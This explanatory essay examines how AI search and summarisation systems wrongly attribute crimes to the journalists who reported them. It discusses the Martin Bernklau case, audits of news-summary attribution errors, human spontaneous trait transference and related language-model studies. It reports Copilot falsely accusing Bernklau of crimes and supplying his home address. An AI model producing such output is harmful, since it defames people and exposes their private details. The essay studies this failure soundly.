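No one seems to have published an experiment in which a model is trained on bylined articles and then asked about their authors. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) comes closest. Its researchers gave every training document an identifier, then used some of the documents to fine-tune the model to cite the identifier of the one that supported its answer. They tested it on documents left out of fine-tuning. Like a byline, an identifier marks where a statement came from, but it doesn't name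 a person, and the researchers didn't test whether the model attributed acts described in a document to its identifier.

Researchers could test the effect of bylines using invented reporters. They would train one copy of a model on crime stories under a reporter's name, a second on the same stories without bylines, and a third on stories about flower shows under the same reporter's name. They would then ask each copy who the reporter is and count the accusations. Varying the number of bylines from one to several hundred would show whether repetition matters, and adding a few sentences about the reporter's job would show how easily a model learns the role.

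*Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (Willison, 2025) gives a harmless example that looks similar. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, asked Olmo 3 for his conference biography. The model's reasoning included false claims that he had co-founded Cohere and worked at Anthropic, both AI companies. His writing about AI companies may have led the model to associate his name with them, but the cause is unproven. A tool that searches Olmo's public training text for phrases matching the answer found documents that had nothing to do with him. An association could still have formed across many documents, even if none of them shared a phrase with the answer.

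### Training and search in the Bernklau case

The training explanation fits Martin Bernklau's case in several ways. His name had appeared on crime stories for decades, his question mentioned neither crime nor his profession, and the answers resembled the way court reports describe defendants.

Training text explains the details less well. If heise online is right that the accusations came from separate cases Bernklau had covered, each defendant probably appeared in far fewer documents than he did, and models tend to recall rare facts poorly. A general association with crime might lead a model to call Bernklau a criminal, but it wouldn't supply one defendant's age or another's escape from a psychiatric hospital. A web search that returned his articles about those defendants would supply these details. The address, telephone number and directions to his home also look more like search results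 than text recalled from training. However, a model can invent an age and a remorseful confession, since so many court reports contain both.

The mostly irrelevant links that The Decoder described can't settle the matter, because they accompanied Copilot's later, correct answer. Copilot drew that answer from the broadcaster's report, and Perplexity, a separate AI search service, gave a similar answer from the same report. So search results could change what such a system said about him, and they may have done so when the accusations first appeared.

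Training and search could also both have contributed. Copilot may have retrieved an article that Bernklau wrote about a defendant, and an association between his name and crime learned in training may have made it more likely to confuse him with the defendant. Comparing Copilot's answers with and without search can no longer separate these explanations, because the web now contains reports of his innocence.

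## Errors of attribution in summaries and AI search answers

An AI search system can turn an accurate crime report into a false accusation even if the model learned nothing about the reporter in training. Suppose someone searches for "Anna Weber" and the name of her town, and the system finds this invented report:

> Widows lost savings to adviser, court hears
>
> Anna Weber
>
> A 54-year-old financial adviser took €400,000 from five widows, according to prosecutors. He forged their signatures and spent the money on cars. He told the court that he was ashamed.
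>
> Karl Brandt will learn his sentence in May.

The system first retrieves pages that match the query. Weber's name appears on every report she has written, so a search for her name returns pages about defendants. Unless the results include a staff profile or an article about her, none of them describes Weber herself.

Software also converts each page to plain text and splits it into passages, often before anyone searches. On the newspaper's website, the position of Weber's name shows readers that it is a byline, but in plain text it is just a name above a sentence about a 54-year-old. Splitting the text before the last line leaves her name in the same passage as the age, the forgery and the shame, and puts Brandt's name in the next passage. Splitting it after the first sentence would separate the forgery from "according to prosecutors". If a newspaper withholds the defendant's name, the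 reporter's may be the only name on the page.

Text from outside the article can also end up in a summary. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, audited the news summaries that three web browsers offer. In a sample they checked by hand, they found 144 summary sentences that the article neither supported nor contradicted. Of these, 19 drew on something else on the page, such as a town's name in the title of an embedded video.

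The system then ranks the passages by how well they match the query, and the passage that names Weber matches best. The passage that names Brandt doesn't mention Weber, so it ranks lower and may never reach the language model. The ranking works as its designers intended, but it can remove the name that would have made the error less likely.

Finally, the model condenses the top passages into an answer. The model has a name, an age, a crime and an expression of remorse, and the query suggests that they all concern one person. It might write that Anna Weber is a 54-year-old financial adviser who defrauded five widows. The word "he" is a clue that the adviser is someone else, but it would not be if the reporter were a man. If the passages come from several trials, the model may attribute several crimes to the reporter, as Copilot did to Martin Bernklau.

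The links beside such an answer would offer little protection. Keene and the Munich publishers could at least point out that the linked pages did not contain the accusations. But Weber's page contains both her name and a description of the crime, so a reader who glances at it may think it confirms the answer.

This sequence is a reconstruction, not a log from a real product. A capable model will often avoid the error by recognising a news report and inferring that the name at the top is the reporter's. Labelling each passage with its author's name would make that inference unnecessary.

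### Wrong publishers and wrong culprits

Researchers use "attribution" and "sourcing" for several kinds of error. Suppose Weber reports in a newspaper, the *Courier*, that prosecutors accuse Brandt of defrauding widows.

| AI answer | Error |
|---|---|
| The *Herald* reports that prosecutors accuse Brandt of defrauding widows | Wrong publisher |
| Weber accuses Brandt of defrauding widows | Wrong source of the accusation |
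| Brandt defrauded widows | Lost attribution |
| Weber defrauded widows | Wrong culprit |

Only the last answer contains a describer error. Naming the wrong publisher doesn't accuse anyone of fraud, although it can damage a newspaper's reputation if the claim is false. Dropping the attribution harms Brandt by presenting an allegation as fact, but it removes Weber from the answer. A describer error can occur only if the answer keeps her name but omits her role.

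Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, uses "entity conflation" to mean the process that turns true facts into a false answer about someone. The term covers both blaming people for wrongdoing they only described and confusing people who share a name, so a count of conflations would not measure how often systems make the first error.

### Summaries of conversations

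A summariser has to keep track of who said what in a conversation. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) divides errors in conversation summaries into ten categories. The first five concern speakers and whole turns, and the others concern details within a turn. Two of the ten could include cases where a summary attributes wrongdoing to the person who described it.

| Category | What the summary does | Could contain a describer error? |
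|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | Puts turns in the wrong order | No |
| Missed turn | Leaves out a turn | No |
| Speaker misattribution | Swaps or misidentifies speakers | Yes |
| Speaker identity bias | Assumes a speaker's gender, race or similar | No |
| Viewpoint distortion | Presents what a speaker said as fact | No |
| Wrong linking | Joins details that don't belong together | Yes |
| Changed meaning | Alters a word or phrase so that the meaning changes | No |
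| Extrinsic conversation | Adds something that nobody said | No |
| Extrinsic context | Adds an outside explanation | No |
| Missed conversation | Leaves out any detail | No |

In one example of speaker misattribution, a person tells an AI assistant that a recipe sounds "very yummy", and the summary credits the assistant with that opinion. This is an error about who spoke, whereas a describer error is about who acted. The two coincide when people describe their own acts. If Brandt tells Weber in an interview "I took the money" and the summary gives those words to Weber, it also attributes his theft to her. If Weber says that Brandt took the money and the summary says she took it, the error is closer to wrong linking than to speaker misattribution.

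Ramnath and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to summarise 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Two experienced annotators checked each summary for each type of error, answering yes or no, explaining the decision and marking the sentences at fault. The researchers settled disagreements.

Most kinds of hallucination appeared in about 15% to 30% of the summaries. Speaker misattribution appeared in at most 24%, the share with any hallucination about speakers or turns, including turns in the wrong order. The conversations had only two speakers, distinctively labeled "Human" and "Assistant". A court hearing has more speakers to mix up, though a newer model might make fewer mistakes.

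Viewpoint distortion, which is similar to dropping "according to" from a claim, appeared in 20.8% of summaries, usually near the beginning. Ramnath and colleagues regard it as acceptable when little is at stake. In a summary of a fraud accusation, it would make one person's claim read as established fact.

They also tested whether language models could find the errors. They measured balanced accuracy:

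balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faulty summaries flagged + share of sound summaries passed)

Guessing scores 50%. The table shows the results for speaker misattribution.

| Model used as grader | Whole summaries | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 58.7% | 55.9% |

A grader that scores 73% can still give more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose 150 of 1,000 summaries name the wrong speaker, and the grader correctly judges 73% of the faulty summaries and 73% of the sound ones. It would catch about 110 of the errors and miss 40, but it would also flag about 230 sound summaries, so about two out of three warnings would be false. A study that relies on such a grader could easily miscount these errors. The graders were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

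The transcript itself can also be wrong. In *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback*, He, Guan and colleagues (2026) give an example of speech-recognition software merging four turns by three people and assigning them all to someone who had said only "Yeah". An accurate summary of that transcript would still misattribute the other turns. He, Guan and colleagues also found that even strong models such as GPT-4o could make subtle mistakes when the transcript was correct. An investigator with a recorded interview about a crime would therefore need to check the audio as well as the summary.

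### Answers drawn from a set of documents

Journalists often give an AI tool a collection of documents and ask questions about it. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested this with 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that retrieves passages and cites them. The questions ranged from a request for the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony with page numbers. They asked each question with 10, 100 and all 300 documents, though ChatGPT could take no more than 100.

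Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15). The paper is inconsistent about which of ChatGPT and Gemini gave 10 answers and which gave 15, but this doesn't affect the overall rate. NotebookLM's citations may have lowered its rate, though the tools also differed in their models and in how they handled documents. The percentages are rough because there were so few answers and only one person annotated them.

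The tools seldom invented people or numbers. More often, they added unsupported descriptions of a document's purpose or audience, or omitted the source of an opinion. In one case, a tool stated a senator's view of TikTok's dangers, expressed at a hearing, as fact. In others, a tool presented the concerns of someone quoted in a news article as its own claims. Phrases such as "is seen as" kept some of the caution but did not identify who held the view.

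Dropped attribution matters in crime reporting because much of it consists of attributed claims. If a summary cuts "prosecutors say" from "prosecutors say Brandt forged the contracts", it turns an allegation no court has ruled on into a statement of fact. Hagar and colleagues did not count dropped attributions separately, because nearly all the errors they found fell into the "miscellaneous" class of the scheme they used. They also report no case in which a tool attributed an act to the person who had described it.

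### News summaries in web browsers

The audit by Xia and colleagues is much larger and comes closer to measuring describer errors. They used three AI browsers (Google Chrome with Gemini, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, and Perplexity's Comet) to collect 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 US news outlets. A language model split each summary into sentences and compared them with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and did neither for 14.7%.

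The hand-checked sample gives more detail about attribution. It covered 880 sentences from 90 summaries.

| | Contradicted by the article | Not verifiable from the article |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences of this kind | 19 | 144 |
| Attribution errors | 11 | 40 |
| Claims made up entirely | 1 | 8 |

The 51 attribution errors make up 5.8% of all the sentences, or more than one for every two summaries. They outnumber the invented claims by more than five to one. Compression was a common cause. Given "A said X" and "B said Y", a summariser might write that A and B said X and Y. In one article, a rights advocate predicted that about 200 immigration agents would make pre-dawn raids, while local officials predicted raids in several cities without giving those details. The summary attributed the details to both.

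That summary named the wrong source but didn't blame anyone for an act. Another error has the form of a describer error, though the act was harmless. A summary credited an article's authors with a book that one of them had written with other people, so it attributed the work of people outside the article's author list to the people who wrote the article. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that current products can confuse writing about something with doing it.

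Xia and colleagues found that summaries of crime stories were about as accurate as those on miscellaneous topics, after adjusting for the browser, the outlet and the lengths of the article and summary. So crime reporting does not seem especially hard to summarise. But these tools had an easier task than answering a name search, because they worked from the page the user was reading and did not have to find or combine several reports.

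Summarisers can also weaken hedging when they condense claims. The researchers often found this in summaries that sounded more fearful than their articles. In a summary of a crime story, this could mean dropping "allegedly".

### News answers from chatbots with search

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent breakdown of errors by chatbots that search the web. Over two weeks in February 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about same-day BBC News reports. Accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini, an older model, to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. In a smaller test without answer options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

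Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories. Failure to find relevant content accounted for 38.8%, and reliance on a related source with different details for 32.7%. "Entity misbinding", or assigning a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place, accounted for 4.5% (67 answers). Dropping or misapplying a qualifier, such as confusing "proposed" with "enacted", accounted for 1.5%. In crime news, the equivalent would be confusing "charged" with "convicted". All three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the figures for the smaller categories are uncertain.

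The 67 misbindings are about 0.5% of all 12,600 answers. The researchers designed some of the wrong options to reflect misattributions, so the chatbots had chances to make such errors but seldom did. However, the prompts asked for specific details of news events. A search for a reporter's name gives a chatbot much less detail, and it may find only related pages. Suzgun and colleagues report that chatbots often answer faithfully from a page that is close to the right one. A system that treated Weber's article as a page about Weber would be doing the same.

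The wording of a question greatly affected the answers. In another test, the researchers changed one detail in each question to make its premise false. One question asked what share of a policy plan the White House had begun or completed according to the Heritage Foundation, a US think tank, but the figure in the article came from a different organisation. Across 100 such questions per chatbot, GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. Accuracy on the altered questions ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4.

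A user who half remembers Weber's name from a fraud story might ask "What was Anna Weber convicted of?" The question already contains the describer error, and the chatbot will repeat it if it answers without correcting the premise. The question about Brian Hood's role in the Securency scandal may have had a similar effect.

### Sourcing errors in the European study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC and European Broadcasting Union, 2025) has the most alarming figures on sourcing, but they mostly concern the link between a claim and its cited source. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers.

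| Significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sourcing, all four assistants | 31% |
| Sourcing, Gemini | 72% |
| Sourcing, ChatGPT | 24% |
| Sourcing, Copilot and Perplexity | 15% each |
| Accuracy, all four assistants | 20% |

A sourcing problem could be a claim that the cited page didn't support, a false statement about where information came from, or a lack of any source. In one answer about Elon Musk, Gemini credited Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper. Gemini also presented the Radio France programme, which was satire, as fact. The companion BBC/EBU toolkit also lists invented sources and misattributed syndicated content, which is material one outlet republishes from another.

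Naming the wrong publisher can still damage that publisher's reputation for accuracy, though it doesn't accuse the publisher of the crimes it covers. In separate BBC research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary contained errors, so a newspaper can lose readers' trust over a claim it never made.

The assistants seem to be improving. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of research. More recently, Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reported on an analysis of Google's AI Overviews in which one claim in nine lacked support in its cited source. That figure also combines different errors, since it would include both a false accusation against Weber and a correct statement with the wrong link.

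### How many of these could be describer errors?

None of these studies counts describer errors separately. The table shows where they would most likely appear and how large those categories are.

| Study | Most likely category | Size of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Ramnath and colleagues | Speaker misattribution | At most 24% of summaries |
| Hagar and colleagues | Any hallucination | 30% of answers |
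| Xia and colleagues | Attribution errors | 31% of flawed sentences, 5.8% of all sentences |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Entity misbinding | 4.5% of wrong answers, 0.5% of all answers |
| BBC/EBU | Accuracy or sourcing | 20% and 31% of answers |

Describer errors are probably a small part of each category. Most attribution errors that Xia and colleagues describe concern who made a statement, and entity misbinding includes the wrong city as well as the wrong person. The percentages can't be averaged into a single rate because they have different units. A summary contains many sentences, and one bad sentence makes the whole summary faulty.

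The categories are not strict upper limits either. If a chatbot used one of Weber's reports on Brandt to answer a question about Weber, a grader using the scheme by Suzgun and colleagues might attribute the error to the choice of source and classify it as a retrieval error. None of the studies systematically searched for reporters by name, so even an exact count of their describer errors could greatly underestimate how common such errors are in searches like Bernklau's.

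## The same error in people: spontaneous trait transference

People who hear someone describe a dishonest act may come to see the describer as dishonest. Psychologists call this spontaneous trait transference. It is a by-product of spontaneous trait inference, in which people infer a trait from someone's behaviour without meaning to. *Spontaneous Trait Inferences From Behavior* (Bott, Brockmann and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical test sentence: "The reporter steps on his girlfriend's feet as they foxtrot." Readers tend to think of the reporter as clumsy. If he had only described another dancer's missteps, transference would still make him seem clumsy.

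Transference changes how people judge the describer without changing what they believe happened. A listener may know that Karl Brandt defrauded the widows and that Anna Weber only reported it, yet still think Weber a little less honest. Copilot made a different error when it accused Martin Bernklau of committing the crimes he had reported on.

In *New Bottles for New and Old Wine*, a doctoral thesis on both effects, Orghian (2017) suggests that transference could harm crime reporters and court witnesses, and that it might influence a jury. The experiments are further from real life, and most use photographs of strangers and short statements about everyday behaviour.

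### The relearning test

Asking people what they think of a describer invites them to form a deliberate opinion. To detect a link that nobody intended to make, psychologists often use a memory test called savings in relearning. It has three steps:

1. **Exposure.** Participants look at photographs, each with a statement in which the person pictured describes someone else. The statement implies a trait without naming it. Weber's photograph might come with "He promised the widows that their savings were safe, then spent the money."
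2. **Relearning.** Participants study the photographs again, this time with single trait words. Weber's comes with "dishonest", which her statement implied. Other photographs come with traits that their statements did not imply.
3. **Test.** Participants see each photograph alone and try to recall the word that went with it.

If participants recall 60% of the implied traits and 50% of the others (invented figures), the extra 10 percentage points are the savings. They suggest that the first step had already linked Weber's face to dishonesty, which made the pair easier to learn. According to Orghian, savings occur even when people can neither recall nor recognise the original statement.

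Donal Carlston, John Skowronski and a colleague found savings for describers with this test in 1995. Skowronski, Carlston, Lynda Mae and Matthew Crawford published four studies of the effect in 1998. In the first, describers became linked to the traits they had described in others, and the link remained two days later.

A link in memory need not damage anyone's reputation, so the second study looked at participants' impressions of the describers. Participants judged describers differently on the specific traits they had described. Someone who had described dishonesty seemed more dishonest, which is a narrower effect than seeming less likeable.

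Listeners might normally assume that people resemble the friends they talk about. To remove this reason for the judgement, the researchers told participants in the third study that they had paired the photographs and statements at random, so the person pictured had no connection with the behaviour. Transference still occurred. The effect appeared again in the fourth study, which used more naturalistic materials.

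Transference also persisted in experiments from 1998 and 2005 in which researchers told participants about it and asked them to avoid it. In *Spontaneous Trait Transference to Familiar Communicators*, Mae, Carlston and Skowronski (1999) found in three studies that participants also attributed traits to familiar people who described those traits in others, even when the traits conflicted with what participants already knew about the describers.

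### The size of the effect

Transference is weaker than inference. In the 1995 experiments, the effect for describers was almost half as large as the effect for subjects. There is a much larger body of evidence on subjects. Bott and colleagues combined 285 results on inference, from 13,630 participants, using this measure:

d_z = average difference between two conditions / standard deviation of that difference

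The average effect size (d_z) was 0.59 across all methods and 0.62 for the relearning test. Bott and colleagues calculate that with an effect of 0.59, about 72% of participants would show a difference in the expected direction, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Their analysis did not cover transference, but if its effect is half of 0.62, the same calculation gives about 62%. This estimate is rough, because halving the savings need not exactly halve d_z, but it suggests that the bias is hard to detect in any one person even though it is easy to detect in a group.

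### Confusion about who did it

Participants might forget who did what. If they later remembered Weber as the person in the story, they would be making an ordinary describer error, which would need no separate explanation.

Carlston and Skowronski tested this possibility in 2005. They made the describer and the subject different genders and gave participants more time with each statement. In another experiment, participants rated each person right after reading the statement, which left little time to forget that person's role. Transference appeared in every case. It also appears when some participants see only describers and others see only subjects, so confusion between the two kinds of photograph can't explain it.

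### A link in memory or a conclusion about the describer

Psychologists have two main explanations for transference. On the associative account, which Skowronski and colleagues set out in 1998, reading about a fraud brings dishonesty to mind, and readers link it in memory to whoever is in view. That link later affects how they judge the person, even if they never concluded anything about Weber's conduct. On the attributional account, readers do infer something about her, perhaps that someone who dwells on fraud must be somewhat dishonest herself.

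Like the random pairings, an experiment by Brown and Bassili (2002), *Spontaneous Trait Associations and the Case of the Superstitious Banana*, favours the associative account. It showed participants objects instead of bystanders. Participants came to associate "superstitious" with a banana that had appeared alongside a description of superstitious behaviour. People don't normally believe that bananas have personalities, so the link must be able to form without a judgement of character. Brown said in The Varsity's *Bananas and black cats* (2002) that people were unlikely to make such associations often. Describers choose what to say, so the experiment doesn't rule out a second process in their case.

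Research on dogs suggests that beliefs about people can contribute to trait transference. *Spontaneous Trait Transference from Dogs to Owners* (Mae, McMorris and Hendry, 2004) examined whether observers attribute a dog's traits to a person who appears with it. When participants knew that the people were not the owners and were there by chance, dog owners still transferred the traits, but participants without dogs did not. For participants without dogs, the effect seems to have depended on a belief about owners and their pets.

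Carlston and Skowronski found another difference in 2005. The halo effect, in which people who learn that someone did a kind thing often credit that person with other good qualities, appeared for subjects but not for describers. If listeners had concluded that Weber was dishonest, they should have thought worse of her in other ways too.

Crawford, Skowronski and colleagues (2007), in *Interfering with inferential, but not associative, processes underlying spontaneous trait inference*, asked participants to judge whether each person was telling the truth. This weakened participants' tendency to link the described trait to the speaker when people described their own behaviour, but not when they described someone else's. The researchers took this as evidence that participants infer traits in people who describe themselves, a process that a competing judgement can disrupt, but merely associate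 traits with people who describe others. The result suggests that checking whether a report is true may not protect the reporter from transference.

Forming a link still takes some mental effort. Wells, Skowronski and colleagues (2011), in *Inference making and linking both require thinking*, concluded from four studies that both effects rely on working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind. However, one 2007 experiment found transference even when participants were also doing another task.

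By the time of Orghian's thesis, researchers seemed to agree that transference was associative. They disagreed about whether inference about subjects was associative too. Orghian, Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2015), in *A Connectionist Model of Spontaneous Trait Inference and Spontaneous Trait Transference*, tried to settle this with a connectionist model, a simple neural network that learns associations. The network had no process for reasoning about character. It did assume that people pay more attention to a subject than to a describer, which produces a stronger link between the subject and the trait. With that assumption, it reproduced four experimental findings:

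- Inference is stronger than transference.
- Showing the subject's photograph beside the describer's interferes with transference.
- The halo effect is greater for subjects.
- Judging whether someone is lying weakens inference but not transference.

The simulation shows that a single process could produce these differences, but people might still use two. The single-process account depends heavily on its assumption about attention, which Orghian later tested. Participants took longer to shift their attention from a subject's face than from a describer's, and eye-tracking confirmed that they looked more at subjects. But inference and transference were equally strong in the eye-tracking experiments, so the extra attention was not accompanied by the stronger inference it was supposed to explain. Participants who looked more often at a subject's face did make more inferences about the subject,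 but there was no such correlation for transference.

Orghian, Ramos and Garcia-Marques (2018), in *You are cruel even if he did it*, later found that a description brings the trait to mind in much the same way in both effects, whether or not the person shown is its subject, but that the link between the trait and the person is stronger for subjects. Both accounts are consistent with this, because a conclusion about someone's character and an association formed with close attention would each leave a strong link.

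*Re-examining Spontaneous Trait Transference from an Attributional Perspective* (2025) returns to the attributional explanation and tests whether particular moderators, conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect, make a difference. If listeners draw conclusions about Weber, it should matter whether she chose to talk about Brandt or read from someone else's script. Her choice should matter less if memory merely links her to the trait, because it could then change the effect only by changing how much attention she gets. Even strong evidence that choice matters would not explain the results with the banana or the random pairings, so it would better support the view that inference sometimes adds to the association than the view that inference replaces it.

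### When a bad opinion of the describer is reasonable

A listener can have good reasons to think badly of a describer. If Weber accuses Brandt while knowing that he is innocent, it is fair to call her dishonest. In transference, however, the listener attaches the trait in the story to her whether or not her own conduct supports it.

| What Weber does | What her conduct suggests about her | Trait that transference would attach to her |
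|---|---|---|
| Accurately reports that Brandt defrauded widows | Perhaps that she is diligent | Dishonest |
| Invents the fraud to ruin him | Dishonest and malicious | Dishonest |
| Mocks him for dropping a tray | Unkind | Clumsy |
| Praises him for returning a lost wallet | Appreciative | Honest |

Experiments can separate transference from disapproval of the speaker by measuring specific traits. Mocking a clumsy person may be unkind, but it isn't evidence of clumsiness, so if participants rate the mocker as clumsier, that suggests transference. Favourable descriptions also help, because disapproval of gossip can't explain why someone who describes an honest friend seems more honest. Randomly pairing photographs with descriptions is a stricter test, because the people pictured haven't said anything that participants could hold against them.

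A false accusation of dishonesty is harder to study because trait transference and a belief that the describer lied would both make the describer seem dishonest. Researchers could tell some participants that the accusation is true and others that the describer made it up. If the first group trusted the describer less than participants trust someone who describes neutral behaviour, a belief that the describer had lied could not be the reason. The difference in trust between the two groups would measure the effect of the lie itself.

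A message may also change how much listeners like the messenger in general, whereas transference concerns a specific trait. Orghian recounts a 1974 experiment by Manis, Cornell and Moore in which listeners thought better of people who delivered messages supporting the listeners' own views, even though they knew that the messengers did not necessarily agree with the messages.

*When You See Others Talk About a Person You Like or Dislike* (Shin, 2017) examined how readers' attitudes to someone described on social media affect their opinion of the person who wrote the post. It tested transference alongside cognitive balance, the idea that people prefer their likes and dislikes to be consistent. Cognitive balance predicts that Brandt's admirers would like Weber less for criticising him, and that his enemies would like her more. Transference predicts that both groups would find her less honest.

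Political attacks can easily mix these reactions. Koch and Obermaier, who studied how voters judge politicians described as unfriendly or incompetent, write that audiences attribute to speakers the traits those speakers describe in others. But voters who think less of a candidate for calling a rival unfriendly may have found the attack unfriendly. Transference is a more likely explanation if voters think a candidate is incompetent after the candidate calls a rival incompetent, unless the attack was badly informed.

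### Names instead of photographs

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which participants could see the describer's face. Ramos, Garcia-Marques and Hamilton (2018), in *Spontaneous trait inference and transference*, used names instead. Fifty-two students read twelve sentences for five seconds each. In half of the sentences, a named person did something, as when Christopher Allen visited a sick friend. In the other half, a named person described a friend's behaviour, as when Paul Campbell said that his friend Isaac could speak three languages.

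After four minutes of solving anagrams, the students saw each name with a trait word and said whether that word had been in the person's sentence. In the trials of interest, the word had not appeared in the sentence. A student who wrongly remembered "intelligent" in Campbell's sentence had probably inferred the trait from Isaac's languages and linked it to Campbell. To allow for guessing and general confusion, the researchers also paired names with traits implied by other people's sentences.

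| Person named | Wrongly remembered the trait implied by that person's sentence | Wrongly remembered a trait implied by another sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 52% | 35% |
| Describer | 37% | 45% |

The students linked traits to subjects but not to describers. For describers, the difference ran in the opposite direction, though it could easily have arisen by chance (p = .21). The pattern was similar whether the researchers asked the students to memorise the sentences or form impressions of the people.

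Ramos and colleagues conclude that transference depends heavily on whether people can see the describer. The person being described is part of what the sentence means, so readers can link the trait to a name alone. The describer is less relevant to the behaviour, and readers may not pay them enough attention without seeing a face. Ramos and colleagues suggest that a politician who criticises a rival on the radio might avoid transference that would occur on television. By the same reasoning, a journalist should face less risk when writing under a byline without a photograph than when reporting on camera.

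Other evidence fits this explanation. In a 2009 experiment by Goren and Todorov, participants saw a photograph and read about the behaviour only after the photograph had disappeared. They still inferred traits about the people described, but transference disappeared. Bott and colleagues also found that, after accounting for differences between test methods, seeing a picture made no significant difference to inferences about the people described.

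The names experiment is too small to rule out transference to names. Each student's result for describers rested on only four answers, two for traits from the describer's own sentence and two for traits from other sentences. Even the effect for subjects was modest (d_z = 0.30). The paper gives its p-value as .03, but the reported t statistic of 2.04 corresponds to about .047, just under the usual limit of .05. If transference to names were half as large as the effect for subjects, an experiment of the same size would detect it less than one time in five. The direct comparison between subjects and describers provides stronger evidence, since the two patterns differed clearly (p = .009).

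The wording may also have mattered. Campbell's sentence named Isaac as the person who spoke three languages, so readers had a better candidate for the trait. In earlier experiments with photographs, showing the subject beside the describer eliminated transference in the relearning test. Todorov and Uleman, who used the false-memory method, found that transference remained but was always weaker than inference. The missing faces and the mention of a friend could therefore both have reduced transference to Campbell. Ramos and colleagues did not include a version with faces, which would have helped separate these explanations. They recommend repeating the experiment with more people.

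A text-only language model reading Weber's article gets her name and her words but not her face. The names experiment comes closest to those conditions, and it found no transference. The studies with photographs are therefore weak evidence that a model would judge Weber dishonest because she reported a fraud, especially if the article names Brandt.

The names experiment can't rule out such a judgement in a model either. Its participants saw each name with one sentence for five seconds, whereas a model's training text may contain hundreds of crime stories under Weber's byline. Repetition could strengthen an association too weak to detect after one sentence, though the experiment did not test this. A model might also learn from text by readers who blame journalists for bad news, which would bias it against Weber without any process like human transference. Only a direct test on models could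 show whether they make such judgements.

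## Whether models judge people by the wrongdoing they describe

No one seems to have published an experiment that tests language models for trait transference, which could make a model rate Anna Weber as less honest because she reported Karl Brandt's fraud. The closest evidence comes from studies of other questions, such as whether a detail about one person affects what a model writes about the next person.

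### Details that carry over to another person

In semantic leakage, an irrelevant word in a prompt influences a model's output. If a prompt says that a man likes yellow and asks for his job, a model may answer that he drives a school bus. Hila Gonen and other researchers had studied this mostly with prompts about a single person, so the models might have been overinterpreting the little information they were given. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether a detail about one person also affects what a model writes about someone else.

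They wrote 246 prompts and made three versions of each.

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Pronoun | He likes koalas. His favorite food is |
| Same name | Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is |
| Different names | Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is |

Software then measured how close in meaning each answer was to "koalas", and did the same for answers to a control prompt without the first sentence. Each comparison scored 1 if the answer to the koala prompt was closer, 0 if the control answer was closer, and 0.5 for a tie. The Leak-Rate is the average of these scores, so 50% would mean that mentioning koalas made no difference.

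The nine models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, and eight small open models. All of them stayed well above 50% even when the names differed, and four leaked more with different names than with matching ones. Leakage therefore doesn't require the model to connect the detail with the person in the question.

If the concept of fraud leaks into a model's answers as koalas do, an article about Brandt could lead the model to describe Weber in words related to dishonesty. It could do the same to a bystander such as Jonas Thiel, because Michael's only connection with koalas is that his name appears after them. Leakage resembles the experiment in which people came to associate a banana with superstition, and it doesn't show that describing wrongdoing makes a person look worse than appearing beside it does. The Leak-Rate also measures how often answers move towards a concept, not how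 far, so a high rate could come from many tiny shifts.

Chen and colleagues also tested a judgement about people, though it concerned gender instead of character. They collected 124 places, jobs, sports and other things that people stereotypically associate with women or men, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store. Someone shopped at the store in the direct version of a prompt and walked past it in the indirect version. The model had to give the person's likely gender.

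Merely being near something associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all the concepts, indirect prompts produced a shift 73% as large as direct prompts did. For four open models, the researchers also measured the shift in the log odds of the next word being "she" or a similar word rather than "he". This shift averaged 0.81 for direct prompts and 0.66 for indirect ones, or 81% as much.

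A model that hardly distinguishes shopping somewhere from walking past might also hardly distinguish committing fraud from reporting it. However, these prompts contained no better evidence of gender, since anyone could walk past a shop, whereas a crime report identifies who committed the crime and often who wrote about it. The prompts were also only a sentence or two long, and nobody in them did anything wrong or described anyone else.

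### Impressions of the writer

The person describing wrongdoing is sometimes the user. For example, a whistleblower who asks a chatbot for advice has to describe the wrongdoing in the prompt, and the model might respond differently as a result. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) examined whether models' activations contain something like a first impression of the person who wrote a prompt. They used two dimensions from psychology, warmth (how good someone's intentions seem) and competence (how able they seem to carry them out).

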